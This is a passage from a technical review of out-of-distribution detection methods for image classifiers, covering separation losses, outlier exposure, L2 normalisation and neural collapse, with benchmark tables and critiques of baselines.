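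However, the cosine term shrinks as the number of classes grows. Under ideal collapse, an ID feature has a cosine of 1 with its own weight vector and $-1/(C-1)$ with each of the other $C-1$ weight vectors. The absolute values add up to 2, so their average is $2/C$, and any feature component outside the class subspace makes it smaller. The term is at most about 0.2 for ten classes, 0.02 for 100 and 0.002 for 1,000. A perfectly separated outlier has a cosine term of zero, so with 1,000 classes the term widens the gap between ID and outlier scores by only 0.002. It can then change how two inputs rank only if their softmax probabilities are almost equal.

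The measured benefit is small even with fewer classes. Replacing the maximum softmax probability with the full score lowered average FPR95 from 2.77% to 2.49% on CIFAR-10 and from 29.96% to 29.47% on CIFAR-100. Most of the detector's performance must therefore come from the training. The NuSA ratio would avoid the shrinkage because, in a network with zero global mean, it equals 1 for an ideal ID feature regardless of the number of classes.

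The cosine term can also give the wrong input the higher score. With ten collapsed classes, a feature halfway between two weight vectors has an average absolute cosine of 0.27, compared with 0.2 for an ideal ID feature. The softmax term usually corrects this, because such a feature gets a probability of at most 0.5 for either class.

### Room for the outliers

The method requires ID features to lie near a low-dimensional subspace that the weight vectors identify, and the feature space to have more dimensions than the classes span. When $C$ classes collapse fully, they span $C - 1$ dimensions, so a feature space with $C$ dimensions would leave one free. If the weight vectors don't sum to zero, they can span $C$ dimensions, and the feature space must then have at least $C + 1$ to leave one free.

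The first requirement is weaker than full neural collapse. Unbalanced classes cause Minority Collapse, a distortion that breaks the simplex ETF, but Wu and colleagues point out that the ID features still occupy few dimensions, which leaves unused dimensions for outliers. They leave open how to find the right subspace when it can't be determined from the weight vectors. Shen and colleagues' method, which learns its subspaces from the features during training, is one possible solution.

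Most image classifiers meet the second requirement, but a narrow network may not. Wu and colleagues tested a smaller Wide ResNet, with 64 feature dimensions, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. If the 100 weight vectors span all 64 dimensions, no non-zero feature is orthogonal to all of them. If they are also spread evenly, the root-mean-square cosine between a feature and the weight vectors is $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125, whatever the feature's direction. Changing the direction of outlier features can then do little to reduce the separation loss, and the loss's advantage over outlier exposure was correspondingly smaller.

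For such networks, Wu and colleagues suggest applying the loss to an earlier layer or inserting linear layers to widen the feature space. A linear layer alone would not add usable dimensions, because the logits would still be a linear function of the same 64 numbers. The network would need a nonlinearity after the new layer, or a wider layer further back.

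## How well the separation loss works in tests

Adding the separation and cluster losses to outlier exposure lowered average FPR95 in all four main comparisons by Wu and colleagues. The reduction was large on CIFAR-100 and small on ImageNet. Shen and colleagues later reran the method and also found an improvement, but on ImageNet some post-hoc detectors did much better without using outliers.

### The experiments and their baselines

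For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues used a WideResNet-40-2, which has 128 feature dimensions, and took the auxiliary outliers from Tiny Images. They tested detection on house numbers from SVHN, on Textures, and on three sets of scene photographs (LSUN, iSUN and Places365). For ImageNet, they fine-tuned both the ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. They tested these on images from iNaturalist, Textures, SUN and Places, and class the last two as near-OOD.

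The main baseline is outlier exposure alone. Wu and colleagues trained this baseline on the same schedule as their own method, because the originally recommended schedule gave much worse results.

The other important baseline is DAL (Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning), from Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. (This is a different group from the one behind ViM.) DAL keeps the outlier exposure loss but makes the outliers harder. For an auxiliary outlier with feature $h$, it looks for a shift $p$ that maximises

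$$L_{\text{OE}}(h + p) - \gamma \|p\|_1.$$

The first term favours shifts that make the network's prediction less uniform, and the second keeps the shift small. After ten steps of gradient ascent on $p$, the network trains on $h + p$ instead of $h$. In the three-class example, moving an outlier from $(0, 0, 1)$ to $(1, 0, 1)$ raises its outlier exposure loss from 1.10 to 1.37. The network must then learn to give uniform probabilities to an outlier shifted towards class 1.

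When Wang and colleagues trained the outlier exposure baseline for 50 epochs instead of 10, its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell from 43.14% to 37.35%, close to the 37.77% that Wu's group obtained. The comparison with outlier exposure therefore looks fair, at least in terms of training time.

### Main results

Each cell gives the average FPR95 followed by the average AUROC.

| ID data and network | Outlier exposure | DAL | Outlier exposure with separation and cluster losses |
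| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40-2 | 3.36 / 99.02 | 2.69 / 98.86 | 2.49 / 98.93 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40-2 | 37.77 / 92.21 | 31.47 / 92.82 | 29.47 / 94.00 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 59.66 / 83.89 | 59.39 / 84.04 | 56.73 / 84.62 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 57.51 / 84.92 | 56.67 / 85.12 | 56.88 / 85.13 |

On CIFAR-100, the new losses cut FPR95 by an average of 8.30 points, so a detector would wrongly accept about 83 fewer of every 1,000 outliers. Half of that gain comes from one test set, house numbers, where FPR95 fell from 38.70% to 17.95%. On Textures, it fell only from 43.05% to 41.70%.

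The improvement on house numbers also depends on the network. With a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 on house numbers rose from 59.40% to 67.40%, although the average over the five test sets still fell from 62.08% to 59.13%. With a ResNet-18, the average fell from 56.96% to 50.34%. The average therefore improved on all three networks, but results on one network do not reliably predict which outliers will become easier to detect on another.

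On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure already accepts so few outliers that there is little left to gain, and AUROC went down slightly.

The ImageNet gains are small, especially on the ViT, where FPR95 fell by less than 0.1 points on both SUN and Places. A likely reason is that the ViT has only 768 feature dimensions for 1,000 classes, so its weight vectors can span the whole feature space and leave no direction for outliers. ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions, and its average FPR95 fell by 2.93 points, compared with 0.63 on the ViT. The two networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

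Classification accuracy did not suffer on ImageNet. It was 76.10% on ResNet-50, against 76.04% with outlier exposure, and 80.29% on the ViT, against 80.05%.

The baselines might have done better with a different score. Wu and colleagues scored outlier exposure and DAL with the maximum softmax probability. Wang and colleagues found that switching to the energy score reduced the FPR95 of outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 from 43.14% to 36.98%, though their network was trained for 10 epochs and the benefit might be smaller after 50. For DAL, the switch made almost no difference on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet it lowered FPR95 from 46.57% to 39.45%, a larger change than any training loss in the table above produced there.

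### Variation between runs and between papers

Wu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR experiments five times because results can vary between training runs. The table below gives standard deviations, calculated from the variances they report.

| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outlier exposure | 3.22 ± 0.04 | 36.29 ± 1.07 |
| DAL | 2.87 ± 0.15 | 30.44 ± 1.49 |
| With separation and cluster losses | 2.49 ± 0.03 | 29.50 ± 0.16 |

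Both CIFAR-100 baselines did better on average than in the main results. The separation loss's lead over outlier exposure fell from 8.30 to 6.79 points, which is still far too large to be due to chance. Its lead over DAL fell from 2.00 to 0.94 points. The standard error is roughly 0.7, so the two methods may well be equally good on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the lead over DAL is only 0.38 points, but this is large compared with the variation.

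The new method varied very little between runs, and Wu and colleagues present this as another advantage over DAL. However, in five runs by Wang and colleagues, DAL averaged 30.17% on CIFAR-100 with a standard deviation of 0.29. The instability in Wu and colleagues' tests may have more to do with how they ran DAL than with the method itself.

POEM, which selects auxiliary outliers close to the boundary of the known classes, is a clearer case of a faulty baseline. On CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 was 2.81% in the DAL paper and 39.24% in Wu's paper. On LSUN alone, the two figures were 0.80% and 94.97%. Gaps this large suggest that Wu's rerun of POEM failed, so the apparent win over POEM should not be treated as evidence.

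Adding the separation and cluster losses to the energy-based training loss lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 42.34% to 35.99%. But Wang and colleagues obtained 36.28% with the energy-based loss alone, so 35.99% is hardly an improvement over a better-trained baseline.

The two papers' ImageNet figures can't be compared. On Places, DAL wrongly accepted 5.83% of outliers in its own paper and 70.55% in Wu's. Wu's group attributes the difference to its choice of images, which include scenes such as hayfields and cornfields that resemble ImageNet's hay and corn classes. The DAL paper also appears to misprint the ImageNet average for outlier exposure. It gives 52.60%, the figure for SUN alone, but the four test sets average 47.93%. DAL's gain over outlier exposure on ImageNet was therefore about 1.4 points, not the 6 that the printed average implies.

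### What each loss contributes

Wu and colleagues trained with each of the two feature losses separately, always keeping cross-entropy and outlier exposure.

| Losses added to outlier exposure | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.36 | 37.77 |
| Cluster loss | 3.62 | 39.91 |
| Separation loss | 2.65 | 33.30 |
| Both | 2.49 | 29.47 |

The separation loss helps without the cluster loss, but the cluster loss helps only when combined with the separation loss. On CIFAR-100, adding the cluster loss to plain outlier exposure raised FPR95 by 2.14 points, while adding it to the separation loss lowered FPR95 by 3.83 points.

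Wu's group explains that the cluster loss controls only ID features and does little to increase their distance from OOD features. This explains why the loss doesn't improve detection, but not why it harms it. The harm may arise because a network trained to pull features tightly towards the class weight vectors also pulls in the features of unfamiliar images that resemble a class. The separation loss would counteract that pull, and the cluster loss could then keep ID features out of the directions that outliers occupy, as intended. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) also reports that a loss that compacts the classes harms detection when used without outliers.

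The table shows single runs, so the harm from the cluster loss is less certain than it appears. Outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 has a standard deviation of about 1.07 points between runs, so a difference of 2.14 points could be partly due to chance. The 8.30-point gain from using both losses is much more certain.

The strengths of the two losses have little effect on FPR95 on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues tried four values from 0.1 to 2 for each, and FPR95 stayed between 2.21% and 2.67% in all sixteen combinations, better than outlier exposure. FPR95 was lowest with both strengths at 0.1. They kept both at 1 for their main results, so they did not pick the setting that did best on the test data.

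The researchers also tested a Euclidean-distance version of the loss to check whether angles matter. It minimises $\|h - w_y\|$ for ID features and $1/\|h - w_c\|$ for outliers. FPR95 rose to 4.63% on CIFAR-10 and 43.20% on CIFAR-100, worse than outlier exposure with no feature loss. They suggest that the cosine version works better because it uses new dimensions.

The comparison is a weak test of that explanation because the Euclidean loss has an obvious flaw. If features can have any length, as the paper's remark about infinite distances implies, an outlier can lower the loss by growing longer in any direction. In the three-class example, the outlier $(8, 13.86, 0)$ lies in the class subspace and has an average inverse distance of 0.06. The outlier $(0, 0, 5)$ is orthogonal to every weight vector, but its average is 0.20. The Euclidean loss is therefore lower for the outlier that the network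 would confidently assign to one of two classes. It would have been fairer to compare the cosine loss with another loss that ignores length.

### How far the features separate

The average cosine between unseen OOD features and the weight vectors of their predicted classes was 0.47 in the ordinary network and 0.00003 in the network trained with the separation loss. For ID features, the average cosine rose from 0.69 to 0.75.

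The figure of 0.00003 is too small to be typical of individual outliers. Even a random direction in 128 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.07 with a given vector. Positive and negative cosines probably cancel in the average, as they can in NC5. The reconstruction error supports this reading, because it averaged 0.86 and would be 1 if the features had unit length and were orthogonal to every weight vector.

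The reconstruction error also shows surprisingly little advantage over outlier exposure. What matters for detection is the gap between ID and OOD data.

| Network | ID error | OOD error | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| With separation and cluster losses | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

Outlier exposure had already produced nearly all of the gap. Both kinds of fine-tuning also moved ID features partly out of the span, which the cluster loss was supposed to prevent. If moving outliers into unused dimensions fully explained the improvement, the last row should be much better than the one above it. The new losses may instead help mainly by changing how features are arranged inside the span.

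Training directly optimises the angle to the weight vectors, so Wu and colleagues also measured the cosine between OOD features and the class means. It was 0.81 in the ordinary network, 0.49 after outlier exposure and 0.31 after the new method. That is a clear improvement, but outliers remain far from orthogonal to the class means. A simple explanation is that, with ReLU features, an outlier can share the global mean with every class and still be orthogonal to the weight vectors, like $(2, 2, 2, 0)$ in the earlier non-negative example.

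Experiments with frozen features also suggest that features matter. When Wang and colleagues trained only the last layer on CIFAR-100, DAL's FPR95 was 43.37%, compared with 29.68% when they trained the whole network. For outlier exposure, the figures were 50.09% and 43.14%. Much of the benefit of losses defined on the outputs therefore also comes from the changes they cause in the features, even though they don't specify what those changes should be.

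### Harder cases

The new losses help little with near-OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, they lowered FPR95 from 25.05% to 24.60%, and AUROC fell slightly from 94.86% to 94.69%. The improvement was larger on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images from 200 ImageNet classes, where FPR95 fell from 19.55% to 17.65%. On resized ImageNet images, FPR95 fell from 7.20% to 4.65%, but DAL reached 3.75%.

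Wu and colleagues tested the separation loss on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have many more training images than others. Average FPR95 was 17.73% with the separation loss, compared with 18.93% for outlier exposure. FPR95 improved from 19.70% to 13.55% on iSUN and from 29.75% to 24.95% on Places365, but worsened from 18.05% to 24.05% on Textures. This is slim evidence that the method tolerates Minority Collapse, because they report only one run per method and don't state how unequal the classes were.

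On a narrow network with 64 feature dimensions for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the separation loss had an FPR95 of 44.26%, compared with 46.41% for outlier exposure. AUROC was practically the same, at 89.09% and 89.04%. Nearly three quarters of the FPR95 improvement came from the Textures dataset. The small gain fits the argument that outliers need free dimensions, and it is consistent with the weak result on the ViT.

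### An independent rerun and a successor

Shen and colleagues retrained Wu's method, which they call PFS, and compared it with their own two-subspace method, RecOE. On CIFAR-10, they used Tiny ImageNet for the auxiliary outliers and trained for 10 epochs. Their tests included Textures, Places365, iSUN and two versions of LSUN, but no images of house numbers. The table gives averages, which cover three runs for most of the fine-tuned methods.

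| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis++, post-hoc | 19.56 | 95.90 | 49.54 | 88.14 |
| Outlier exposure | 13.76 | 97.53 | 61.94 | 81.58 |
| PFS | 8.95 | 95.43 | 60.19 | 83.27 |
| VPC | 15.12 | 96.51 | 56.50 | 84.70 |
| RecOE | 4.36 | 98.68 | 36.32 | 91.06 |

In the rerun, Wu's method again lowered FPR95, on CIFAR-10 even without house numbers among the tests. But AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.1 points, a much larger loss than in the original experiments. A detector can have a low FPR95 and a poor AUROC if the few outliers it accepts get very high scores, or if the few ID inputs it rejects get very low ones. Someone who plans to use a threshold other than the usual 95% might therefore prefer plain outlier exposure.

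On ImageNet, the separation loss beat outlier exposure by 1.75 points, compared with 2.93 in the original paper. VPC, which arranges features around predefined reference points instead of the classifier's weights, did better than the separation loss on ImageNet but worse on CIFAR-10.

Wu's method compares less well with post-hoc detectors. Mahalanobis++ beat it on ImageNet by more than 10 points of FPR95 without using any outliers. Mahalanobis++ did better only on far-OOD images, with an FPR95 of 27.93% against 52.23%. On near-OOD images it did slightly worse, at 71.16% against 68.16%. Shen and colleagues ran the post-hoc detectors on a network with 68.72% classification accuracy, while the fine-tuned networks were at about 76%, so the methods were tested on different features. They didn't test Mahalanobis++ on a network trained with the separation loss, which would show whether the training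 or the score explains the gap.

RecOE provides some evidence that the score contributes more than training the network. With the network frozen and only the two subspaces learned, RecOE's FPR95 on ImageNet was 46.78%, 13 points below that of PFS. Training the network as well lowered it to 36.32%. More than half of RecOE's lead over PFS therefore came from a better way of scoring existing features, though the exact split is unreliable because the two methods started from different networks.

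The separation loss pushes an outlier until it is orthogonal to every weight vector, whereas RecOE penalises a feature for fitting the other group's subspace only until its reconstruction error there reaches a set margin. Removing this penalty raised RecOE's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 4.36% to 29.19%, while removing a separate penalty that makes the two subspaces orthogonal raised it only to 4.77%. Keeping individual outliers out of the ID subspace evidently matters much more than making the two subspaces strictly orthogonal.

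### Dependence on the auxiliary outliers

Any method that trains on auxiliary outliers relies on their resemblance to the outliers it will meet later. Wang and colleagues express this as a bound for outlier exposure. Let $R$ be the trained network's expected loss on ID data plus $\alpha$ times its expected loss on real outliers. Under certain assumptions, with high probability,

$$R \leq \min_\theta \big[R_{\text{ID}}(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{aux}}(\theta)\big] + \alpha L\, W(D_{\text{real}}, D_{\text{aux}}) + \text{sampling error}.$$

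The first term is the lowest loss that any setting $\theta$ of the network's weights could achieve on ID data and auxiliary outliers. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between real and auxiliary outliers, the smallest average distance the auxiliary outliers would have to move to turn into the real ones. $L$ limits how quickly the outlier loss can change as an input changes. More auxiliary images reduce the sampling error but not $W$, unless they also cover new kinds of outlier. The formula is only an upper limit, so detection may fail when $W$ is large but can also succeed, as it did when outlier exposure with natural photographs detected emojis.

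Wu and colleagues used only one source of auxiliary outliers for each ID dataset, so their experiments can't show how much the separation loss depends on that source. Their CIFAR setup was also favourable, because the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of that collection. Even with CIFAR-100 images from the same collection as the training outliers, the gain in the near-OOD test was very small.

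Later work can't easily repeat that setup because the creators of Tiny Images have withdrawn it on ethical grounds, as *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) notes. In the rerun with Tiny ImageNet instead, Wu's method had an FPR95 of 8.95% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.49% originally. Shorter training and different test sets contributed to the gap, but outlier exposure also got worse, with its FPR95 rising from 3.36% to 13.76%.

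Shen and colleagues ran a more direct test on RecOE. They used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 other ImageNet classes as auxiliary outliers, instead of the much broader ImageNet-21K. RecOE's FPR95 was 63.57%, only 5.6 points better than outlier exposure's, and its AUROC was 5 points worse. In the full ImageNet experiment, it had beaten outlier exposure by more than 25 points of FPR95. The smaller number of ID classes may also have contributed to the difference, but RecOE learns a subspace from its outliers, so its performance would plausibly depend on their variety.

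*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) attributes its gains to more diverse auxiliary outliers, which it creates by mixing images. It also cites evidence that outlier-based methods tend to do worse on large-scale tasks, which is consistent with the ImageNet results here. Near-OOD inputs are the hardest to guarantee that the outliers will cover. *BootOOD* argues that even a carefully chosen outlier set may miss the fine distinctions between the known classes and their closest neighbours.

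## Training for collapse without real outliers

Some methods train on ID data alone, without auxiliary outliers. They rearrange the ID features and rely on unfamiliar inputs landing elsewhere. One method fixes the length of every feature, another collapses a late layer while keeping an earlier one spread out, and a third, BootOOD, builds artificial outliers from ID features.

### Fixing the length of features

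Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, were among the first to study how collapse relates to OOD detection. They divide each feature by its Euclidean length before it enters the last layer:

$$z = \frac{h}{\max(\|h\|_2,\, \varepsilon)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They call this L2 regularisation, but it adds no penalty to the loss, and later papers call it L2 normalisation.

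Normalisation makes collapse happen earlier because it leaves the optimiser fewer ways to lower the loss. In the three-class example, a network without normalisation can double the logits of a class 1 feature at $(8, 0, 3)$ by moving it to $(16, 0, 6)$. After normalisation both features become $(0.94, 0, 0.35)$, so the extra length doesn't change the logits. The network can raise the class 1 logit only by turning the feature towards $w_1$ or lengthening $w_1$. Normalisation also gives all features equal length from the first epoch, which is close to one of the two conditions in NC2.

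Haas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs and averaged the results over 15 runs. Normalisation greatly increased collapse, lowering the NC1 measure from 2.69 to 0.17 and the distance from NC3 from 0.26 to 0.04.

To detect outliers, they fitted a separate Gaussian to the training features of each class and scored each new input by its density under the mixture of these Gaussians. This score is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, but each class has its own covariance. It comes from an earlier method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which trains for 350 epochs without normalisation. The table shows average AUROC and classification accuracy over 15 runs.

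| Network and training | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, ordinary, 350 epochs | 91.5 | 87.5 | 89.4 | 93.5 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary, 60 epochs | 91.2 | 82.4 | 84.1 | 89.8 |
| ResNet-18, normalised, 60 epochs | 93.8 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 92.7 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary, 350 epochs | 95.5 | 87.1 | 89.4 | 93.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary, 100 epochs | 94.4 | 83.7 | 88.0 | 91.6 |
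| ResNet-50, normalised, 100 epochs | 94.5 | 89.4 | 91.5 | 94.1 |

The main benefit is speed. The normalised networks needed 17% to 29% of the usual training time to match or slightly beat the fully trained ones, except for ResNet-50 on house numbers. Results also varied less between runs. On house numbers, the worst score among the 15 ResNet-18 runs rose from 87.7% to 92.4%. For ResNet-50, the worst score rose from 90.3% to 92.7%, but the best fell from 98.7% to 95.5%.

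It is less clear whether collapse caused the improvement. Over 350 epochs of ordinary training, AUROC rose as the angles between class means became more equal, with a correlation of −0.894 between AUROC and how unequal the angles were. But almost anything that improves during training would correlate with AUROC in this way. Haas and colleagues found no correlation after epoch 150, when the networks had done most of their learning, although the worst results continued to improve.

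Their other tests also gave no sign that still tighter collapse would have helped. They switched two unrelated features of the architecture on and off, which produced four kinds of normalised network with NC1 between 0.154 and 0.171. The most collapsed kind had the lowest average AUROC on house numbers, 93.2%, and one of the least collapsed had the highest, 94.4%, though these differences are small. Haas and colleagues do not present collapse as the only mechanism.

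### Normalising in training but not in testing

In a follow-up paper, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) proposed a second reason why normalisation helps. They still normalise features during training, but at test time they score each input by the length of its unnormalised feature vector, $\|h\|_2$.

Once features are normalised, the loss doesn't depend on their length, so its gradient $g$ with respect to $h$ must be orthogonal to $h$. If a training step moved the feature directly by $-\eta g$, Pythagoras' theorem would give

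$$\|h - \eta g\|_2^2 = \|h\|_2^2 + \eta^2 \|g\|_2^2.$$

If training updated features directly, every step would lengthen them, and features that moved more would end up longer. Real training updates the network's weights instead, and weight decay counteracts growth, so this is only a tendency. To check it, Haas and colleagues grouped training images by the final length of their features and found that the longest features had changed most during training. They suggest that common visual patterns receive the most updates, so length comes to measure how familiar an image is.

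With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, normalisation raised the AUROC of feature length from 77.8% to 97.4% on house numbers and from 81.0% to 88.7% on CIFAR-100. Without normalisation, the network gave features of almost the same average length to CIFAR-10 images, house numbers, scrambled images and random noise. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and Qin's explanation of short OOD features, which is that only training features get pushed outwards. Haas and colleagues attribute the similar lengths to collapse. NC2 requires equal lengths, and they hypothesise that the easiest way for a network to achieve this is to produce similar lengths for every input, including OOD ones.

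On this account, normalisation helps because it removes the pressure to equalise lengths. Haas and colleagues state that their method does not need neural collapse. The two papers therefore give quite different reasons why the same operation works.

Longer training did not improve the length score either. Training the normalised ResNet-50 for 350 epochs instead of 100 raised classification accuracy from 94.1% to 94.6%, but it also raised FPR95 on house numbers from 7.8% to 24.8%. FPR95 also worsened on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

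The method has clear limits on harder training data. For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, normalisation raised AUROC on house numbers from 65.7% to 85.4%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 63.5% to 62.0% and reduced classification accuracy from 46.5% to 39.9%. The later paper *Don't Collapse Your Features* still uses normalisation, combining it with Mahalanobis distances, but rejects a loss that explicitly pulls each class together.

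### What a collapsed layer loses

Some systems have to do more than reject unfamiliar inputs. A robot, for example, might need to detect a new kind of object and then learn to recognise it. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) argue in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* that these two tasks require opposite feature geometries.

They measure transfer, the second task, by freezing a trained network and fitting a small classifier to its features, using labelled images of the new classes. A fully collapsed layer would do badly on this task because it keeps only the information about which trained class an image resembles. It discards details, such as the shape of a petal, that the network doesn't need to tell the trained classes apart.

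They solve this by using different layers for the two tasks. The main part of the network, the encoder, produces features that training keeps spread out. A short block called the projector then turns these into collapsed features, from which a final linear layer computes the logits. Transfer uses the encoder's features, while classification and detection use the whole network.

### Keeping the encoder spread out

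To prevent collapse in the encoder, Harun and colleagues reward high differential entropy, which measures how widely a continuous distribution spreads. For features with density $p$, it is

$$H(p) = -\int p(h) \log p(h)\, dh.$$

If the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, halving the width of a cloud lowers its entropy by $d \log 2$. Entropy has no lower limit here, so the entropy $H$ of the whole distribution goes to minus infinity as every class shrinks to a point. Adding $-\alpha H$ to the training loss therefore makes the loss go to infinity as the features approach complete collapse.

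The density $p$ is unknown, but the distances between features in a batch give an estimate. Where features are dense, each has a close neighbour. For $N$ features, the estimate is

$$H \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n} \log\Big(N \min_{i \neq n} \|h_n - h_i\|_2\Big) + \log 2 + \gamma,$$

where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. This is the formula for one dimension. In $d$ dimensions, the logarithm of the distance should have a factor of $d$ and the constants change. The difference doesn't affect training, because constants have no gradient and $\alpha$ can absorb the factor. After scaling each feature to a unit vector $z_n$, so that a few very long features can't dominate, the loss becomes

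$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_n \log \min_{i \neq n} \|z_n - z_i\|_2.$$

A feature whose nearest neighbour is 0.1 away contributes 2.30 to the sum, and one whose nearest neighbour is 0.5 away contributes 0.69. The slope's magnitude is one over the distance, so the loss pushes the closer pair apart five times as strongly. The loss ignores class labels, but a batch of 512 images from 100 classes contains about five images of each class. In a collapsed layer, an image's nearest neighbour would usually be from the same class, so the loss mainly counteracts NC1.

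In a small experiment with ten ImageNet classes, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 reduced the average transfer error from 77.78% to 64.96% but increased classification error on the ten trained classes from 9.2% to 12.8%. The main experiments use a much smaller $\alpha$ of 0.05.

### A frozen projector

The projector has two layers with a ReLU between them. In the VGG17 network, they take the feature from 512 entries to 2,048 and back to 512. Harun and colleagues set the weights of both layers to a simplex ETF and never train them. They then normalise the output to unit length, as Haas and colleagues did, and pass it to a trainable last layer.

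For $D$ dimensions, the standard simplex ETF matrix is

$$P = \sqrt{\frac{D}{D-1}}\left(I - \frac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Multiplying a vector by $P$ subtracts the average entry from every entry and rescales the result slightly. With $D = 3$, for example, $(6, 0, 0)$ becomes $(4.90, -2.45, -2.45)$.

This operation removes only one direction, so it compresses very little by itself. The projector's layers are not square, so they must use some rectangular version of $P$, and the step from 2,048 entries to 512 does discard dimensions. Most of the collapse must still come from training, as the encoder learns to produce features whose variation within a class disappears in the frozen layers. The frozen ETF also does not guarantee NC2, because its vectors correspond to the projector's hundreds of units, while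 NC2 concerns the means of the 100 classes.

In practice, freezing the projector instead of training it lowered NC1 from 0.498 to 0.393, detection error from 74.00% to 65.10% and classification error from 15.10% to 12.62%. The distance of the last layer's weights from a simplex ETF fell only from 0.515 to 0.490.

### The trade-off between detection and transfer

Harun and colleagues trained five networks on ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes. They tested detection and transfer on the same eight datasets, including flowers, birds, aircraft, pets and artistic renditions of ImageNet objects. They measured detection error as FPR95 with the energy score. A lower NC1 means tighter collapse.

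| Network | Layer | NC1 | Detection error | Transfer error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.175 | 87.62 | 41.85 |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.393 | 65.10 | 66.36 |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.762 | 86.17 | 47.72 |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.341 | 69.70 | 63.08 |
| ResNet-34 | Encoder | 0.737 | 85.06 | 50.65 |
| ResNet-34 | Projector | 0.252 | 70.52 | 61.60 |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.769 | 90.89 | 52.63 |
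| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.748 | 83.16 | 63.53 |
| ViT-Small | Encoder | 1.610 | 91.37 | 51.05 |
| ViT-Small | Projector | 0.822 | 82.14 | 62.61 |

In every network, the projector is more collapsed than the encoder, detects better and transfers worse. The contrast is largest for flowers. In VGG17, detection error on flowers was 81.76% with the encoder and 42.35% with the projector, while transfer error rose from 25.10% to 64.51%. Detecting a flower only requires determining that it matches none of the trained classes, whereas identifying its species requires details that were irrelevant to those classes.

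The finding matches that of Masarczyk and colleagues, whose high-temperature training improved NECO's detection but made features less useful for other datasets. A network can avoid this trade-off by using two layers. Compared with an ordinary VGG17, the full method lowered transfer error from 49.54% to 41.85% and detection error from 94.92% to 65.10%, while classification error rose only from 12.18% to 12.62%.

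### Whether tighter collapse caused better detection

Harun and colleagues conclude that stronger collapse improves detection. Across the layers of one VGG17 network, NC1 had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error. But apart from any difference in collapse, deeper layers have processed the image further and are closer to the labels than earlier layers, and either difference could improve detection.

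Comparisons between networks distinguish these explanations better, and they do not support the simple claim that more collapse causes better detection. The ordinary VGG17 is much more collapsed than the treated encoder (NC1 of 0.766 against 2.175), yet its detection error is higher (94.92% against 87.62%). The treated ViT-Tiny is slightly less collapsed than the ordinary one (NC1 of 2.748 against 2.467), yet its detection error is lower (83.16% against 90.17%).

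Harun and colleagues also trained many variants of the VGG17 method. The table lists them from most to least collapsed, with collapse measured in the projector's features for variants that have a projector.

| VGG17 variant | NC1 | Detection error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last layer also a frozen ETF | 0.088 | 69.49 |
| No entropy term | 0.260 | 67.46 |
| Wider projector | 0.320 | 69.73 |
| Batch normalisation in the encoder | 0.372 | 69.47 |
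| One-layer projector | 0.375 | 87.37 |
| Full method | 0.393 | 65.10 |
| Entropy term twice as strong | 0.428 | 65.87 |
| Squared-error loss | 0.469 | 71.84 |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.00 |
| No L2 normalisation | 0.579 | 68.93 |
| Ordinary network | 0.766 | 94.92 |

All five variants that collapsed more tightly than the full method detected worse, whereas they should have detected better if collapse drove detection. Among the ten variants with a projector, the correlation between NC1 and detection error is only 0.07, or about 0.2 when the variant with the one-layer projector is excluded.

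The one-layer projector does not fit the pattern even within a single network. It reduced NC1 from 1.673 in its encoder to 0.375, but detection error rose from 86.55% to 87.37%. Adding a second frozen layer lowered the error by 22 points with almost no change in NC1, so most of that improvement must come from something else in the two-layer design, perhaps the ReLU between the layers.

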